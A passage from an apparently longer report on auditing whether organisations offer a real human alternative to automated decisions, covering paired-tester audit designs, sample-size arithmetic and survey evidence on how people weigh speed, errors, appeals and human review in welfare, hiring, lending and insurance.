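At an airport, two testers with similar documents could join the same line a few places apart. They would toss a coin to decide which of them declines the photo, then repeat the test at other airports and times of day. They would not have to deceive anyone, since both are real travellers and either may decline. To test a bank, a regulator could put matched test files through the ordinary process without telling staff which ones they are. An outsider should not invent loan applicants, because a false application may be fraud.

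| Stage | What testers do or vary | What they time and record |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the route | Search for it for ten minutes, using only what any customer can see | Whether they find it, how long it takes, and whether staff mention it unprompted |
| Asking | Use the official wording in half of the requests and a vague question such as "Do I have to?" in the rest | The reply, the number of times they have to ask, and any false statement |
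| Waiting | Start both routes at the same time of day and week | Time from first contact until an answer takes effect |
| Treatment | Dress and behave alike on both routes | Extra checks, added documents, and remarks that fit a list written beforehand |
| Result | Submit files with a known right answer, half of them containing an error that an attached letter corrects | The decision, the reasons, whether they address the letter, and whether anyone carries the decision out |

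The letter tests whether the human reviewer exercises real judgment. If Marta's test file contains proof of parental leave and the reviewer still counts seven months of unemployment, the review fails, even if the reply is polite and on time.

The auditor should also vary the testers' age, sex, ethnicity and accent, one at a time and at random, because a route that works for a confident native speaker may fail for someone else. Whoever classifies the remarks should not know which route the tester took.

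An auditor can test for delay with relatively few people. Suppose the difference in time between paired testers has a standard deviation of about 3 minutes, and the auditor will accept an extra minute on the human route. If the routes are really equal, 56 pairs give an 80 percent chance of showing that the manual check is at most a minute slower on average, with a 5 percent risk of a false pass. Testing for rare events takes more people. If 5 percent of travellers get extra screening anyway, and the auditor wants to rule out an increase of 5 percentage points, about 235 testers must take each route. They should be spread over many airports, since hundreds of visits to one checkpoint would mostly measure how its own officers behave.

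For insurance appeals, an encouragement design like the bank's letter about its opt-out would work better, because auditors should not invent patients. An auditor could take a random sample of new denials and offer half of the patients free help with an appeal. If 40 percent of that half appealed and 25 percent of the half had their denials overturned, compared with 11.5 and 9.3 percent of the other half, the offer would have produced 28.5 extra appeals and 15.7 extra reversals per 100 patients. Assuming that help does not improve the appeals people would have made anyway, about 55 percent of the extra appeals succeeded. The auditor would learn how often appeals succeed against denials that patients now leave unchallenged but would appeal if offered help.

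Testers know the route exists, lose nothing by waiting and are paid to persist, so they will finish many requests that a worried traveller or a sick patient would abandon. The auditor cannot remove this bias, so they also need the organisation's count of everyone who began a request, including those who gave up, and interviews with a random sample of people who never made one.

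## Surveys of what people want from a human decision

Surveys can help set the equivalence margin by showing which differences between the human and automated routes matter to people, and how much speed they would give up for accuracy. For example, an auditor who finds that the human route takes eleven days longer needs to know what the delay means to the people who wait before judging whether it is too long. Surveys cannot show how well either route works.

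### Trading weeks for wrongful refusals

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) asked 987 Americans in February 2022 whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program handle a welfare benefit application. In the scenarios, public servants took eight weeks, and the AI was one to six weeks faster but made 5 to 30 percent more false rejections. Each participant rated all 36 combinations of speed and error rate from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

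Of these participants, 506 answered for themselves, and the rest answered from another group's point of view. Among the 506, making the AI a week faster offset the drop in average rating caused by a 2.4-percentage-point increase in false rejections. A second study, in September 2022, asked 1,462 people in Britain about Universal Credit, a benefit for which the survey gave a four-week wait. In that study, making the AI a week faster offset a 5-point increase in false rejections.

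These rates show how ratings change with speed and accuracy, not the point at which people accept the AI. When the British participants considered an AI exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, their average rating was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint.

Suppose the officers at Marta's bank took two weeks longer than the software. Judging by the American rate, applicants would accept the delay if wrongful refusals fell by about 5 percentage points. Judging by the British rate, they would have to fall by 10. The bank should not simply adopt either rate, because one is twice the other and both concern benefits, not loans.

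The unit is also uncertain. If public servants wrongly reject 30 percent of applications, "5 percent more" could mean 35 percent or 31.5 percent. A third study, with 800 Americans in December 2024, avoided this ambiguity by displaying the resulting rates. Participants were told that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30 percent of applications. They were shown pairs of AI programs and chose one program from each pair. For each 1 percent cut in waiting time, they tolerated a 0.2 percent increase in false rejections.

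A week is 12.5 percent of 40 working days, so saving one was worth a 2.5 percent increase in false rejections. That is close to the 2.4 in the first study, but it is a relative increase, which raises the error rate only from 30 to 30.75 percent. If participants in the first study also read the percentages as relative increases, they were accepting less than one extra false rejection per 100 applications for each week saved, and a margin based on 2.4 percentage points a week would be about three times too wide.

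### Claimants and everyone else

About a fifth of the first American sample received welfare benefits. In all 36 combinations, these claimants were less willing than other participants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale. The gap in Britain was 5.7 points. When claimants make up a fifth of a sample, a gap of this size lowers the overall average by only about 1.2 points, so a poll of the general public would largely hide it.

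In the third study, claimants gave accuracy nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much. An agency that defends a less accurate system by pointing to its speed may therefore be offering claimants something they value less than the public does. Claimants might also accept a longer wait for a human if the human made fewer mistakes. That is only an inference, because participants chose between AI programs and their choices were hypothetical.

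Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British study paid them for close guesses. The researchers found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits made the guesses more accurate.

*False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, covered only the first two studies and concluded that non-claimants had no insight into claimants' preferences. The published version is more cautious. In the third study, claimants misjudged non-claimants too, underestimating how much they cared about accuracy. The evidence still supports putting people who depend on the decisions on the panel that sets the margin, instead of asking officials to imagine their views.

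### Choosing between hiring systems

A *conjoint experiment* measures several preferences at once. Participants choose between packages whose features vary at random, and researchers calculate how much each feature changes a package's chance of being chosen. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (September 2026) describes such an experiment, in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems that might evaluate them.

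| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start on request (opt-out) | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
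| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |

Participants chose systems with an appeal 57.9 percent of the time and systems without one 42.3 percent of the time, the 15.6-point difference shown in the table. Putting a human in charge of the decision mattered to them about as much as preventing two-thirds of wrongful rejections.

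The researchers caution that comparisons on this scale are not rates at which people would exchange one feature for another. An employer therefore cannot use these figures to argue that offering an appeal makes up for 11 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. If the scale did give such rates, an appeal would be worth about 11 percentage points fewer wrongful rejections, because 20 percentage points fewer are worth 28.5 points.

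The experiment also tested why people value these features. An appeal was worth 15.6 points on average, and its value changed by only 0.1 points between error rates of 10 and 30 percent (90 percent interval −2.0 to 2.2), well within the 5-point margin the researchers had registered beforehand. If applicants wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, and its value rose in proportion to the error rate, it would have been worth about 8 points at the lower rate and 23 at the higher.

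The opt-out and the bias audit also passed this equivalence test. Human involvement did not, because its value fell by 4.6 points as errors became more common. The error-correction explanation predicts a rise instead, though the fall was not significant in a second statistical model.

Participants did take the error rates into account, choosing systems 64 percent of the time when the rate was 10 percent, 50 percent when it was 20, and 36 percent when it was 30. This makes the result good evidence that applicants want more from an appeal than the correction of mistakes, such as respect or a chance to be heard. However, they may also have trusted the appeal less when the employer made more mistakes, which would have cancelled out its greater usefulness. And since the lowest error rate was 10 percent, the result doesn't show how much applicants value an appeal when the system is almost always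 right.

### Deciding and supervising

Whether people think a human makes the process fairer seems to depend on what the human does. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues studied this in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), using a scenario about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let out property, then ran an online experiment with 223 participants. Participants considered a human working with an AI more able and more benevolent than an AI alone. Those who thought the decision-maker had ability and integrity also tended to consider the process fair.

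Yurrita and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and AI supervised by a human. In one, the human supervised every decision, and in the other, only those about which the AI had low confidence. These results fit the idea that people want a human to make the decision and care less about having one supervise the AI, though they do not show that supervision makes no difference.

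The appeal in the hiring experiment is the closest match to a manager's review after an AI rejection, although participants only read that a re-review was available and were not rejected themselves. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* also cites a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who conducted it. A bank that advertises review by a senior manager but takes two months to complete it may therefore have its priorities wrong.

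### How the setting changes the answer

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, assigned 777 Americans to one of four scenarios and asked how acceptable human and automated decisions would be. The table gives the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable:

| Scenario | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% |
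| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% |

Participants significantly preferred humans in every scenario except insurance. Acceptance of human decisions varied much more than acceptance of automated ones, so the preference for a human depends largely on how much people trust the humans in that setting. Other details of the scenarios may also have affected the ratings. In the prison scenario a company set the length of the sentence, and in the insurance scenario a person's risk of heart disease affected the premium. Many people might object to either arrangement whoever made the decision.

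Some participants wanted a human who could consider more than the data, for instance when a young adult or an immigrant lacks a long credit history. Others worried that an employee's mood, prejudice or sales quota would affect the result. A bank could address both concerns by letting officers consider new documents and measuring how much their decisions on the same file differ.

Bosri and colleagues asked about acceptability without specifying how long each kind of decision took or how often it was wrong. Their results can help a regulator decide where a human alternative matters most, but not what equivalence margin to set.

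### A right that many people do not know about

People cannot act on a preference for a human if they do not know they may ask for one. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a survey of 1,480 residents, conducted a year earlier by the research firm Invior. According to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026), 37 percent did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, while 11 percent did not know they could ask what an organisation does with their data.

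The real gap may be wider. Respondents saw a list of rights that included an invented one, the right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37 percent believed it was genuine. If people who did not know the real right ticked it as readily as they ticked the invented one, only about 41 percent of the sample knew it. This estimate is rough because the two rights sound alike and some people may have confused them. The respondents belonged to a citizens' panel, and only 15 percent of those invited completed the questionnaire, so they were probably more interested in public affairs than most residents.

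The survey also asked respondents whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about them that it could not explain, and 19 percent said yes. Of these, 44 percent had complained to the organisation and 39 percent had not complained at all. Among those who had not, 31 percent did not know that they could, and 27 percent did not know where or how. The question as reported was about unexplained decisions, which people can make too, although PPC Land treats them as automated.

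### What people say and what they do

Surveys can exaggerate how much people want a human decision, because asking for one in a survey takes little effort. In the hiring experiment, an appeal was a line on a screen, whereas a real appeal involves letters, waiting and sometimes an unpleasant phone call. Participants also had to choose one of the two systems, so the results do not show how many would have refused both.

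Behaviour can overstate approval. On average, the job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8 percent doubted that employers had the right to decide this way but still intended to apply. People who need work may accept a process that they consider wrong, so an employer cannot treat a large number of applications as approval.

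The results also depend on what choice people are offered. The 78 percent who picked the AI in the Philippine field experiment were choosing only who would interview them, so they may well have shared the job seekers' preference for a human decision.

The way a survey presents a feature can also affect how much people seem to value it. In the British welfare study, Dong and colleagues told some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Those participants believed this, but the information did not significantly change their ratings of the AI. The job seekers, however, clearly favoured systems with an appeal. They often saw a system with an appeal beside one without, while each British participant read the same information about appeals in every round. People may notice a safeguard mainly when they can see the alternative, and most real applicants see only one process.

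Marta's bank could measure what people do by telling a random sample of applicants about the opt-out and offering them an officer's decision with a real wait of 3, 10 or 20 days. If 25 percent chose the officer at 3 days, 22 percent at 10 and 8 percent at 20, extending the wait from 10 to 20 days would deter far more people than extending it from 3 to 10. The bank should then set its margin for time well below 20 days. But even a wait that deters few people may be unfair to someone who needs the money by Friday, so the bank should also ask those who declined the officer what problems the wait would have caused them.

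### Satisfaction with a nominal human

The job seekers only slightly preferred a system in which the AI makes suggestions to one in which it screens applicants first. The difference was 3 percentage points and did not grow measurably as errors became more common. But the systems are very different for a person the AI would reject, because a human can overrule a suggestion but doesn't see a screened-out application before the rejection. Most of the approval apparently came from the words "human decides", even though they were untrue for the applicants the AI screened out, who most needed a human.

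*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cites older research with similar findings. People judged a procedure fairer when they could state their case, even if they did so too late to change the decision. They were also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much.

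An organisation could therefore raise satisfaction by employing someone like Anna, who never opens a file. The evidence on appeals gives some support to the argument that a hearing has value even when it changes nothing, but that argument applies only if someone listens. Marta would hardly feel respected if she learned that nobody had read her employer's letter.

Future surveys could measure this danger by telling participants how well the human review works. A conjoint experiment could tell some participants that reviewers catch nine errors in ten, tell others that they catch one in ten, and give the rest no figure. Suppose an appeal adds 16 points when participants have no figure but only 4 when they know that reviewers catch one error in ten. Then, at a bank whose reviewers perform that badly, three-quarters of the appeal's popularity would come from customers not knowing how poor the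 review is.
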